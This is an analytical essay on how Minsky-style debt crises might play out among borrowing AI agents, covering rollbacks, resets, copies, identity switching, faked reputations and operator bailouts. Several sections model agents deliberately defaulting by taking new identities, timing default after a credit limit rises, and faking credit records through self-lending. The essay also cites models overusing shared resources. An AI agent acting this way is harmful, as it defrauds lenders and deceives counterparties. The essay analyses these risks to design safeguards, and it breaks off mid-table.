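The response was more selective than a rollback, although people often call it one. Detrio (2017) documents in *EIP-779* that new software moved all the ether in a list of accounts at block 1,920,000 to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Other balances and past payments did not change. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who add new blocks to the chain, adopted it.

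Some of the others kept the old chain going. Buterin (2016) explained six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, that everyone who had held ether before the split now held coins on both chains. A loan coded into a contract before the split would likewise exist twice afterwards, with a borrower and a lender on each chain. A promise made outside the blockchain to pay "100 ether" would leave the two sides arguing about which coin they had meant.

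Cronos, a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com, underwent a full rollback in August 2026. According to White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow more than $75 million from a lending platform. The chain's validators, who maintain the ledger, then discarded 11,000 blocks, nearly two hours of history (Daodu 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*).

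The rollback cancelled the loans, but the attacker had already moved about $6 million to Ethereum, where Cronos's validators could not reverse anything. It also undid everyone else's transactions from the two hours it covered. An agent that had sold data for 5 during that time would have lost the 5, while the buyer kept the data. An agent that had repaid a loan would have got its money back and owed it again.

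White notes that halting Cronos was relatively easy because it has few validators and Crypto.com controls many of them. But I doubt validators would do the same for an ordinary debt crisis. Both interventions reversed a theft or an exploit, whereas in Minsky's account the lenders agreed to every loan. Undoing months of excessive lending would also undo months of other trade.

### Who the debtor is

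The debtor could be the instance that negotiated the loan, the identity whose key signed it, or the operator. An instance makes a poor debtor because it may end with the task and owns nothing itself. An identity is a better one because its account and record survive a reset. A lending contract can seize collateral from the account even if no one knows who is behind it, but can take only what the account holds.

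PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, which found that an AI wallet can't own property, take on legal obligations or bear liability under current US law. Gamma Law expects courts to treat a transaction that an agent made with delegated authority as if the user had made it directly. If they do, a company that resets its agent will still owe any debt the agent incurred on its behalf.

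This is one firm's forecast, and some cases will be harder. An agent might borrow more than its operator intended, and the lender and operator could then dispute whether it had the authority. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users may all bear some responsibility for harm. That problem is probably smaller for loans than for accidents, because a careful lender can identify the borrower before it pays out. Bank of Bots, for example, checked the human operator's identity before making its loan.

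An agent can't easily become a debtor in its own right by forming a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that existing rules require legal persons to oversee a company's management. Even if an AI system acquired a company, the system's owner would remain liable for what the system had done earlier as the owner's tool.

Several proposals would make the debtor easier to find. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons. A lender could then look up whom to sue, even if the agent had been reset.

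*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Any AI instance with the right digital key could act for it, within that key's limits. Lenders wouldn't need to decide whether today's instance is the same agent as yesterday's, because the company would owe the debt whichever instance was running.

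Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose only what they had put in. If the research agent were an A-corp with 30 in cash and a debt of 105, the lender would lose 75. Courts could make the owners pay in some cases, such as when the owners had given the company too little capital or mixed its money with their own.

An A-corp would be much closer to the firms Minsky described than today's agents are, because it would persist, have its own money and be able to fail. The reform would make it clearer who owes a debt, but it could make more defaults possible by separating the agent's money from its owner's.

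Some agents might have no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the shipowner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's operating funds. A memory wipe would leave those funds in place, but creditors would get nothing if the agent had already spent them.

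Kolt doubts that the threat of losing money would make an agent more careful, because AI agents don't value money or freedom by default. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that any agent with goals needs money and computing time to pursue them. I think the threat's effect depends on how long the agent's goals last. An agent that manages a shop for years has reason to protect the shop's account, but an instance whose only goal is to finish a report tonight has little reason to care about a penalty that a later instance will face next month.

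### A borrower restored from before the loan

Suppose the research agent crashes on Tuesday afternoon, after borrowing 100 but before spending it, and the operator restores it from that morning's snapshot. Its plan still begins with borrowing 100 to buy data. If it follows the plan without checking its account, it takes out a second loan and owes 210 on Friday. Or it might notice the 100 in its account, mistake it for income and spend it on something else.

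A reset agent could plausibly pay the same debt twice. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank and then restored it to a point before the payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials, but made no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore. The bank's protection against duplicates failed because the restored agent's request differed slightly from the original, so the bank treated it as a new payment.

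In the loan example, the operator would probably owe the full 210, since the lender could not have known the second request was a mistake. But the operator would also have an extra 100 in cash. If it noticed the error quickly, it could return the money and lose little more than the interest.

The obvious safeguard is for a restored agent to read the ledger before it does anything else. Zheng and colleagues propose, but had not yet built, a log kept outside the agent that records actions it can't undo. After a restore, every new request would be checked against that log. Few designs seem to address the problem. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

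A restored agent can check a ledger only for debts recorded on one it can find. If it promised in a private message to pay a supplier 20, and only the supplier kept a copy, the agent has to decide whether to believe the supplier.

### Two copies of one borrower

Copying an agent doesn't create a second loan, but somebody has to decide whether the copy shares the first one. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describe three possible rules for copies, though they apply them to work that agents have promised to do rather than to loans:

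- The copy is a new supplier with its own account and duties.
- The copy is extra capacity that the original licenses out. A temporary worker with no account does each job, and the original collects the payment.
- The copy is a successor. It inherits the original's standing commitment but not its money, and the two share a single duty for each job, which either can fulfil.

On a loan of 100, the first two rules would leave the original owing the full amount. The successor rule would let the lender collect the 100 from either copy, but only once. All three rules protect the lender reasonably well as long as the original keeps its cash.

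A rule that split the debt in half would be much worse. Suppose the debt is 100, the original has 120 and the copy starts with nothing. The original pays its 50, the copy can't pay the other 50, and the lender loses 50 although the original still has 70. So a rule that divides a debt between the original and the copy should also divide the money, or leave both liable for the whole amount.

Gurney and Morstatter tested their rules in a simulation with 16 original agents, 16 copies and eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. Under every rule, the agents completed the same tasks at the same times. But the number of economic participants was 40 when copies counted as suppliers or successors, and 24 when they counted as licensed capacity.

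If a lender sets credit limits per agent, copying the agents could double their debt without raising their income. For example, if each supplier could owe up to 20, the 16 originals could owe 320 in total. Counting the copies as suppliers would raise this to 640, but the agents would still have only the same 64 tasks from which to repay it, because all of them shared four computing slots.

The simulation can't show which rule handles default best. Every task succeeded, so no shared duty failed. The original agents also started with no money, so it made no difference whether a copy inherited their money.

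Copies with access to the same account can also promise more money than it holds. If both see a balance of 120, each may promise the full 120 to a different supplier. The ledger will stop them from spending the money twice, but it can't prevent the conflicting promises unless the copies record them there.

### A creditor that forgets

The creditor can also be reset. If the claim is on a shared ledger and the contract collects payment automatically, forgetting does no harm. If the creditor kept the only record in its own memory, the debtor still legally owes the money, and an honest one would pay it, but the creditor may never ask.

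Forgetting can also make a sound agent act as if it were short of cash. Suppose a creditor holds 10 in cash, must pay 30 tomorrow and is due to receive 40 from a customer that morning. If its operator resets it tonight, and it keeps a record of its bills but not of the customer's debt, it expects to be 20 short. To raise the 20, it might sell assets at 70 per cent of their value, which would cost it nearly 9. Or it might refuse to renew a loan to another agent, which could then fail because it can't make a repayment that the creditor didn't need.

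### Resets and lenders' memory

In Minsky's account, lenders are cautious after a crisis and become less so as it recedes. Berger and Udell (2004), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, tested a version of this on American banks between 1980 and 2000. They argued that after a wave of loan losses, a bank's loan officers gradually get worse at spotting bad loans, because some of the experienced ones leave and the rest get out of practice. The data on loan growth, interest rates and lending standards supported the idea.

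AI agents' memory of a crisis doesn't have to fade, because an operator can give the notes from the last crisis to every new lending agent. But an operator can also delete all the notes in a moment. The effect of deleting them depends on what the agents had learned.

The lender that initially estimates a default rate of 5 per cent starts by lending 20. After 100 periods in which a borrower defaults ten times, its estimate is about 9.2 per cent and it lends only 11. A reset erases the record of those defaults and nearly doubles its lending, back to 20.

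After 100 periods without a default, the same lender offers 120, and a reset again takes it back to 20. The reset removes the optimism that built up during the calm, but a borrower that owes 120 and relies on renewal now has to repay 100 immediately. The lender's refusal to renew the full loan can start a collapse, even though nothing had happened to the borrower.

If an update wiped the memories of 1,000 such lenders, each with one borrower, the credit they offer would fall from 120,000 to 20,000 overnight. Resetting 50 lenders a week would instead cut credit by about 5,000 a week for 20 weeks, giving borrowers some time to find other lenders or pay down their debts. An operator that wants to remove excessive optimism should therefore reset lenders gradually, or apply the lower limits only to new loans.

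These examples assume that the estimates are in the agents' own memory, not in outside credit scores, and that the agents rely on that memory when they lend. The simulated town of Regmi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Recovery after a default

Default can harm people and firms for years. In the United States, a bankruptcy can stay on a person's credit report for ten years. When a firm closes, its staff take what they know to other jobs, and a new firm has to rebuild much of that knowledge.

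An agent's skills are mostly stored in its model's weights, which a default doesn't affect. If the operator also saved the agent's notes, the restored agent can probably work as well as before on the day it is reset. I find this the most convincing part of the argument that such crises are harmless. A wave of defaults among agents could leave creditors with large losses but destroy much less productive capacity than a wave of company failures.

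Fast recovery can help creditors too, if the reset doesn't cancel the debt. Suppose the research agent hands over its 30, still owes 75, and goes back to earning 10 a week after costs. If the lender charges no further interest and receives all the earnings, the agent clears the debt in eight weeks. The lender would lose the 75 if the agent were shut down or if the reset cancelled the debt.

The agent may still struggle to start earning because it needs working capital but has an empty account and a default on its record. It can resume work if the old lender lends it a little more, a customer pays up front, or the operator adds funds.

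Quick recovery might also bring the next crisis sooner. After a human debt crisis, borrowers and lenders usually stay cautious for years, which keeps new borrowing down. If operators restored both to their state before the defaults, the borrowers would be ready to borrow again at once, and the lenders would not remember the defaults that gave them reason to refuse.

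## Whether an agent can abandon a debt by taking a new identity

An operator that resets an agent after a default can also give it a new identity, leaving the debt and the bad record with the old one. A lender that knows who the operator is can pursue the operator like any other debtor. But on a public blockchain, a lender may know only the borrower's key, and anyone can create another key in seconds.

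In Minsky's account, borrowers default because they have run short of money. A borrower that can take a new identity might also default while it still has the money to repay, at a time it chooses.

### Names that cost nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studied this problem in the early days of online auctions. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

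Nearly everyone cooperates when players can't change their names, because everyone can punish a cheater in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return under a new one and meet a partner who again expects cooperation.

Players can deter cheaters from changing names by treating newcomers badly. Under an arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players usually cheat newcomers, who accept this to become established. A cheater who changes names has to go through the same treatment again. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a quarter leave, it falls to about 0.86.

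Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than distrusting newcomers. For example, if everyone agreed to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheated, a single mistake would end all cooperation. Distrust does more harm in markets with many short-lived agents, because more of the participants are newcomers.

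### When walking away pays

Suppose a new identity costs 10 and, for its first 30 days, earns 10 a day less than an established one because customers distrust it. An agent that abandons its identity loses 10 + 30 × 10 = 310. If the agent could repay its debt and faces no other penalty, it gains by abandoning the debt once it owes more than 310.

| Cost of a new identity | Income lost per day | Days of probation | Walking away pays above |
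| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 310 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 400 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 910 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 160 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 10 |

These figures ignore discounting. An agent that discounts future income at 1 per cent a day would abandon its debt once it reached about 268, instead of 310. If its operator plans to shut it down in a week, probation can cost it at most seven days' lost income, so the threshold would fall to 80 or less.

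An agent may gain the most by leaving well after its debt passes 310. Suppose it owes 320 and expects a lender to raise its limit to 1,000 next week. It gains 10 if it leaves now. If it waits, borrows up to the new limit and then leaves, it gains 690, minus a week's interest. Its repayment record will be perfect until it leaves.

The cost of a new identity also limits how severe any other penalty attached to the old one can be. A lender might want to refuse a defaulter credit for a year, but an agent that can take a new identity for 310 would do that instead of waiting.

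### How a better reputation can increase temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how much a good record is worth to an agent. The only decision maker is one agent that sells a service. Its reputation consists of an average rating F and a maturity M, both between 0 and 1. M measures how much recent evidence supports the rating. Customers entrust the agent with business worth v(F, M), which increases with F and M and is zero if either is zero.

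In each period the agent can choose to:

- work honestly, which earns a fee f on each unit of business. It also chooses a quality q, which costs c(q) and improves its future rating;
- cheat, which lets it keep a share θ of the business. It then pays a re-entry cost k and starts the next period with a newcomer's reputation.

The platform may also require a stake equal to a share s of the business, which a cheater forfeits. Each unit of stake costs an honest agent an amount a per period, because the money is locked up. Income one period from now is worth β times as much as income today, with β below 1.

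Let V be the most the agent can earn from a given reputation onwards. Cheating pays if

(θ − s)v − k + βV(newcomer) > (f − as)v + max[βV(next) − c(q)].

Here V(next) is the value of the reputation the agent would have after a period of honest work, and the agent chooses the quality that maximizes the bracketed expression. A better reputation raises both sides of the inequality, because the agent has more to steal and more future income to lose.

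The condition becomes simple if reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. An agent then gains nothing by paying for quality, and without a stake, honest work is worth fv / (1 − β). In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, f is 0.06, θ is 0.7, k is 0.05 and a newcomer gets business of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the most an agent can have. If β is 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v. Cheating is worth 0.7v, minus 0.05 for re-entry, plus about 0.005 for the newcomer's future income. Cheating is therefore worth more than honest work once v exceeds about 0.45.

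In this example, the agents with the best reputations are the ones that gain more by cheating than by working honestly. A more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, would value honest work at 1.2v and would never gain more by cheating. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation only when θ is greater than f / (1 − β).

A borrower fits the model if v is the credit it can get and f is its profit on each unit of credit. A seller may only be able to steal part of what customers entrust to it, but a borrower with unrestricted cash can keep everything it borrows. With θ at 1 and β at 0.9, default is profitable once v exceeds about 0.11.

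Some defaulters may not need a new identity. Gatta and colleagues also consider a cheater that keeps its identity and receives a bad rating. If its rating is still better and its record longer than a newcomer's, cheating is more attractive than if it had to start again. A credit score that deducts only a few points for a default could therefore encourage default.

Gatta and colleagues derived these results from equations and did not test any AI agents. The slow-change formula probably understates the temptation to cheat in one respect, because it assumes a cheater's business stays at a newcomer's level forever, whereas real agents can rebuild a reputation. The model's customers also respond only to reputation and never consider whether an agent's good reputation has made cheating worthwhile. How much debt can build up depends largely on whether lenders consider this.

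### If lenders expect agents to leave

A lender that knows the cost of leaving can lend less than that amount. In the simple case above, the safe limit is 310 for an established agent, but lower for a newcomer, which has less to lose. A newcomer that changes its name after d days of probation pays 10 and has to repeat those d days. Its debt should therefore stay below 10 + 10d, a limit that rises from 10 on the first day to 310 after 30 days and then stays there, however good the agent's record becomes.

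With limits like these, unsecured debt per agent could not keep growing through a long calm, so Minsky's build-up would stop early. But lenders would have to know what a new identity costs and see everything an agent owes, including its debts to other lenders. An agent that runs out of money would still default, whatever the limit.

If a new identity costs a few cents, an agent's first loan should be no more than a few cents unless the lender has some other protection against default. Clawloan, the lending protocol that offered new agents at least $10, would need such protection.

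### If lenders trust growing scores

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents without assets use their reputation as collateral, which is damaged if they default. A lender can't sell a damaged reputation, so the lender recovers nothing. The penalty also can't exceed the cost of starting over under a new identity, however high the agent's reputation score.

The scoring lender whose limit starts at 20 and rises by 1 after each clean period would lend too much to both new and long-standing borrowers. It would lend 20 to a newcomer that can abandon the debt at a cost of 10. If each period is a day, its limit would pass 310 on day 291 and keep rising.

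Suppose 1,000 agents open accounts with this lender on the same day and always borrow the maximum. On day 291 each owes 311 and gains by leaving, so the lender could lose 311,000 even though no agent's income has fallen. If the agents had opened their accounts at random times over a year, only about three would reach that point each day, and the lender could tighten its limits after the first defaults.

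A change that affects all agents could make those with different debts abandon their identities at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents have debts spread evenly between 20 and 310, and none gains by switching to a new identity. Demand then falls, and an established identity earns only 5 a day more than a new one. The cost of switching drops to 160, so about 517 agents gain by defaulting, although all of them may still be able to pay.

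As in Minsky's account, a modest fall in income has made many borrowers default at once. These defaults could also cause more defaults. If lenders respond by cutting credit to every agent, an established name has one less advantage, so agents give up even less by abandoning their names and debts.

This outcome occurs only if lenders ignore what borrowers would lose by leaving, and if borrowers hold money they can move. An agent that has spent its loan on computing capacity that the lender can seize has much less to gain by leaving. The agents or their operators must also choose to abandon debts when it pays. An operator could forbid its agents to do this, or instruct them to do it whenever it pays. Agents that manage their debts with the same software would be especially likely to leave together.

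### Bonds and entry fees

A bond is money that an agent deposits and loses if it defaults. With a bond of 200, the agent in the simple case would take a new identity only if it owed more than 510. But the bond is collateral for 200 of that debt, so the safe amount of unsecured credit is still 310.

Locking up a bond of 200 costs 20 a year at 10 per cent, which an established agent could probably afford, but an honest newcomer with 50 can't post the bond.

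Friedman and Resnick note that bonds need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. This is less of a problem for loans than for services, because a ledger can show whether a payment arrived.

In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, a stake of a tenth of the business would be enough to stop cheating if β is 0.9, reputations barely change, and locking up the stake costs 3 per cent a period. But they prove that a larger stake never improves the quality an honest agent provides, and may reduce it, because each unit of future business becomes less profitable.

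An entry fee works without an authority to judge behaviour, but it is hard to set when players differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once gains a player about 1, so the fee must be about 100 to deter the rich. Poor players then stay out, because a lifetime of play is worth about 10 to them.

### Probation

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in September, sets out a detailed probation schedule. The schedule limits what agents may spend rather than what they may borrow, but a lender could raise borrowing limits in similar steps.

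| Level | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait before the next level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

An honest newcomer that needed to spend $1,000 a day, or $21,000 over its first three weeks, could spend at most $7,350 in that time.

Sharif acknowledges that a patient fraudster could reach the top level after 60 days or more, but suggests that operating honestly for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. I doubt this would deter many fraudsters, because honest business can be profitable and reaching the top level raises the daily limit from $5,000 to $200,000.

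An operator can also complete the probation before it defaults, by opening a second identity a month earlier while the first continues to earn as usual. Leaving then costs 10 plus the expense of giving the second identity a plausible record, which could be far less than 310. Sharif's draft caps total spending by all of a developer's agents, but the cap works only if the developer can't open another account under a different name.

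### Registries and manufactured reputations

ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where agents can register an identity and collect ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had appeared in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

A large registry may contain few working agents or honest ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to mid-May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

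The ratings were cheap to manipulate. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, one perfect score was enough to lift the median agent's average to 90, and submitting it cost about 0.3 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if their first funds came from the same account, directly or through other reviewers. They flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87 per cent of rated agents on Base with none, compared with 16 per cent on Ethereum. A shared source of money doesn't prove collusion, since unrelated reviewers might have used the same service. But even if many of the flags are wrong, a lender could hardly rely on ratings that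 cost so little to fake.

Reputations can also be easy to build elsewhere. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* describes an agent, found by the security company Socket, that proposed 103 code changes to 95 software projects within days of joining GitHub. Digital Bytes warns that someone could build up an ERC-8004 score and sell the identity, which the standard allows because each identity is a transferable token. A defaulter might therefore skip probation by buying an established identity.

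Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only with proof of a real transaction. That would help less with credit records, because an operator could lend 100 from one of its identities to another, collect it the next day and repeat this 100 times. The loans and repayments would be real, and the operator would pay only the transaction fees.

AgentValve is designed to limit losses however many identities a fraudster creates. Agents decide how much to trust one another, and a payment goes through only if chains of unused trust connect the payer to the recipient. If honest agents extend a total of 20 in trust to a fraudster's identities, they can lose at most 20. The limit held when Zhang and colleagues tested it with up to 10,000 fake identities.

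A new seller on AgentValve can gain initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount that others can then risk on it. If lenders used the same rule, a newcomer would pay 50 to borrow 50, which makes sense only if it expects to borrow many times. Approving a typical payment also costs 4 to 21 cents, which is high compared with the average x402 payment of about 26 cents.

The limit can also rise during a calm period, because a customer's trust in a seller grows by the amount of each payment the customer rates positively. Ten such payments of 5 add 50 to what the customer could later lose. AgentValve stops a fraudster from gaining trust by creating more identities, but the fraudster can still gain it over time through well-rated sales.

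### Identities tied to an operator

If each agent's identity is tied to a verified operator, a lender can trace an old default to that operator even after the agent changes its name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which a person signs a time-limited permission for each agent. The framework also records a fingerprint of the agent's model, but this can't show which of two identical copies borrowed the money, so the signed permission is more useful to a lender.

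Operators would have to give up some privacy and pay for identity checks. A dishonest operator could still recruit other people to register agents, or set up a company with no assets.

Friedman and Resnick describe an intermediary that checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each market. To preserve privacy, it uses a cryptographic method that prevents it from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. Other players distrust anyone without a certificate. In their model, this scheme restores nearly full cooperation without mistreating newcomers. But an honest operator whose agent defaults through bad luck can't start again in that market.

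Linking an operator's agents can make a single default much more expensive. Suppose an operator has 50 agents, and lenders put all of them on 30 days of probation if any one defaults. If probation costs 10 a day per agent, a default costs the operator 15,000, so abandoning one debt of 1,000 no longer pays. But abandoning all 50 debts costs the same 15,000, so a joint default pays once the debts average more than 300.

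An honest operator could suffer too. If one of its agents fails because a customer didn't pay, the other 49 lose their good standing on the same day, and any that depend on renewed loans may fail as well.

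## What changes when an operator refills an agent's account

An operator can pay its agents' debts to keep them in good standing. Re-provisioning an agent means giving it new funds or starting a funded replacement to carry on its work.

Refilling an agent's account and replacing the agent have very different effects on a creditor. The research agent had 30 left and owed 105. If its operator adds 75, the agent repays the loan on time, and the operator bears the loss instead of the lender. If the operator gives the 75 to a replacement with a new account, the work resumes just as quickly, but the lender finds only 30 in the old account and has to pursue the operator for the rest.

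Refills seem to be routine, judging by Chainalysis's data on active wallets. If operators always refilled the debtor's account, no agent would have to pay its own debts, and the fifth premise would be false.

### Minsky's stabilisers

Minsky also thought that outside money could stop a debt crisis. His argument in *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986) relies on a large government and a central bank, as *Minsky's Analysis of Financial Capitalism* (Papadimitriou and Wray, 1999) explains.

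In a recession, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise, so the government runs a deficit. The deficit supports employment and the profits that firms use to pay their debts. It also gives banks and investors a safe asset, government bonds. Before the Second World War, the American government was too small for this to work, at about 3 per cent of national output. Federal spending later reached 20 to 25 per cent. Unemployment rose to 8.9 per cent in May 1975, but disposable income did not fall in any quarter between 1973 and 1975.

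A large firm or bank may still default, and its creditors may then have to sell assets to pay their own debts. The central bank can prevent this by buying doubtful assets, or by lending to the creditors if they agree not to foreclose. It can do so on any scale because it creates the money it lends.

A refill can work like a central bank's loan. The computing reseller that owed 1,212 and had 120 in cash would have been 168 short after selling its remaining capacity in a hurry. If its operator lends it 1,092, the agent repays its lender, keeps the capacity and sells it over eleven months for 1,320. It can then repay the operator, and nobody loses anything.

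An operator can't create money, so to refill an agent's account it has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell something, and all three are harder in a crisis. If it raises the cash by selling tokens that other agents have used as collateral, rescuing one agent could force others to sell.

Operators are an even poorer substitute for government deficits. Their money does raise other agents' incomes when the agents they fund buy from one another. But an operator whose customers have stopped buying will probably cut its agents' budgets, whereas a government's deficit grows automatically in a recession.

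In the earlier example, ten agents bought one another's reports on credit until each owed 16 a week in interest and earned only 10. Their operators could cover the gap for a total of 60 a week. But each agent would still owe 200, so the operators would have to keep paying for as long as the lender kept charging interest.

### How many failures a reserve can cover

Suppose an operator runs 200 agents that each owe 50 to other operators' agents, and it holds 1,000 in reserve. If 5 per cent of its agents fail with nothing in their accounts, it needs 10 × 50 = 500, which the reserve covers. If 30 per cent fail, it needs 60 × 50 = 3,000 and is 2,000 short. It can rescue 20 agents and let 40 default. If it divides the reserve equally instead, each of the 60 gets about 17 and they all default.

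The operator's reserve can cover 20 failures a month. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing each month, independently of the others, more than 20 will fail in a single month about once every 860 months. If a shared fault instead makes 30 per cent fail in one month out of 20, and about 3.7 per cent fail in each of the other months, the average number of failures is the same, but the operator runs out of money about once every 20 months.

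Refilling protects an operator well against independent failures but poorly against shared ones. With 2,000 agents, the operator would need a reserve of about 6.5 per cent of their debts, instead of 10 per cent, for the same protection against independent failures. To survive the shared fault, it would need a reserve of roughly 30 per cent however many agents it ran.

These figures assume that failed agents have no money left. If each of the 60 were only 10 short, the operator could rescue them all for 600. But rescues recur, and at an average cost of 500 a month, each of the 200 agents must earn its operator an extra 2.50 a month to keep the reserve full.

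Operators could share a reserve. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank, run by software on a blockchain, that holds one pool of money behind the accounts of many owners' agents. In the paper's experiments, the bank needed 52 to 77 per cent less idle money than separate wallets did. The paper also shows that a shared buffer is too small when many agents need money at the same time if it grows only with the square root of the number of users, a common rule of thumb.

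The shared bank could itself cause many agents to run short at once. AgentBank invests part of its money, and if its assets fall to 90 per cent of what it owes, it pays out only 90 per cent of each outside payment. An agent with plenty in its account could then send a supplier 50, but the supplier would receive 45.

An operator's reserve can also be safe but unavailable. Xiang and colleagues report that after the KelpDAO exploit in April 2026, the market for USDC on Aave's Ethereum platform stayed 99.87 per cent lent out for four days. Depositors with $1.89 billion there could not withdraw. An operator that had put its reserve of 1,000 in that market to earn interest could not have rescued even ten agents.

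Operators may also hold too little in reserve because part of the benefit of a rescue goes to the failed agent's creditors, and to those creditors' creditors, none of whom helped to fund it. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for cyber attacks. In their model, organisations that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger when an attack would spread further.

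### What happens when everyone expects a rescue

In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) studied firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China that could spend more than they earned because the state would cover the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. He called their budget constraint "soft" and argued that it becomes softer as a rescue seems more likely. Firms with soft budgets respond less to prices and waste more, and they may demand more than the economy can supply.

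Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of failing before it repays a loan, and the lender would then recover nothing. The lender must charge 25 per cent interest to break even. If the lender believes the operator would rescue the agent nine times out of ten, the chance of a loss drops to 2 per cent and the break-even rate to about 2 per cent. For a safer agent with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the break-even rate drops from 5.3 to 0.5 per cent. The gap between the two agents' rates therefore shrinks from almost 20 percentage points to about 1.5. The lender has little reason to examine either agent, because its risk depends mostly on whether the operator would step in.

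Cheap credit can make a losing project look profitable. Suppose the riskier agent can borrow 100 for a job that pays 115 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. At 25 per cent interest, the agent would lose money even if the job succeeded. At 2 per cent, it gains 13 when the job succeeds, and the operator usually pays the 102 owed when it fails. If the operator always paid, it would lose an average of 10 per loan, after counting the agent's gains.

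An operator has more control over its agents than a government has over its firms, because it writes their instructions and can cap their borrowing. The problem should therefore be milder, at least if the operator checks what its rescues cost. It could be severe if the operator runs hundreds of agents and judges them by finished jobs or revenue.

No one appears to have tested whether language models borrow more when they expect a refill, but the models can overuse a shared fund. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical team of agents that share a pool of service credits, refilled once a day. Each agent gains by using the credits freely, so the pool runs out early and even the frugal agents have to stop. The framework also cites GovSim, an experiment in which language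 models shared renewable resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it.

An operator could give each agent a quota of refills, or charge for them. A charge works only if the agent's instructions give it a reason to care about its balance.

One rescue need not change anyone's expectations. In *Soft budget constraint*, Kornai pointed out that single bailouts do not by themselves make a budget constraint soft. If an operator refills an account after a one-off software fault, lenders have little reason to expect it to do the same after a bad investment.

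### How rescues can feed a build-up

Routine rescues also hide failures from lenders. Suppose all 200 agents always borrow the maximum from the scoring lender, whose limit for each agent starts at 20 and rises by 1 after each period without a default. In every period, ten agents fail, and the operator pays their debts and then restores its reserve to 1,000. The lender records no defaults, so it raises the limit for all 200 agents, including the ten that failed.

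At first, the ten rescues cost 200 a period. After 81 periods each agent owes 101, and the same number of rescues costs 1,010, which is more than the reserve. By then the lender estimates each agent's default rate at about 1 per cent, because the operator's refills have let failing agents repay their loans. The true failure rate has been 5 per cent throughout.

This is close to Minsky's view of how rescues changed the American economy. According to Papadimitriou and Wray, the United States had no financial crises between the end of the Second World War and 1966. Crises then became more frequent and more severe, and each intervention that stopped one encouraged behaviour that made the next more likely. Minsky's remedy was to combine rescues with supervision of what banks owned and owed. To supervise agents in a similar way, lenders would need to see refills as well as repayments. A public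 ledger records both, but a lender may mistake an operator's deposit for a customer's payment unless it knows which accounts belong to the operator.

### Operators as the real borrowers

A lender that relies on the operator needs to know what the operator has promised. Suppose 60 agents fail, owing 3,000 in total, and the operator has 1,000 in reserve and other assets worth 5,000. The operator could cover the whole debt if it has committed all its assets, but only a third of it if it has committed just the reserve.

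| Arrangement | What lenders can claim | What they are likely to get |
| --- | --- | --- |
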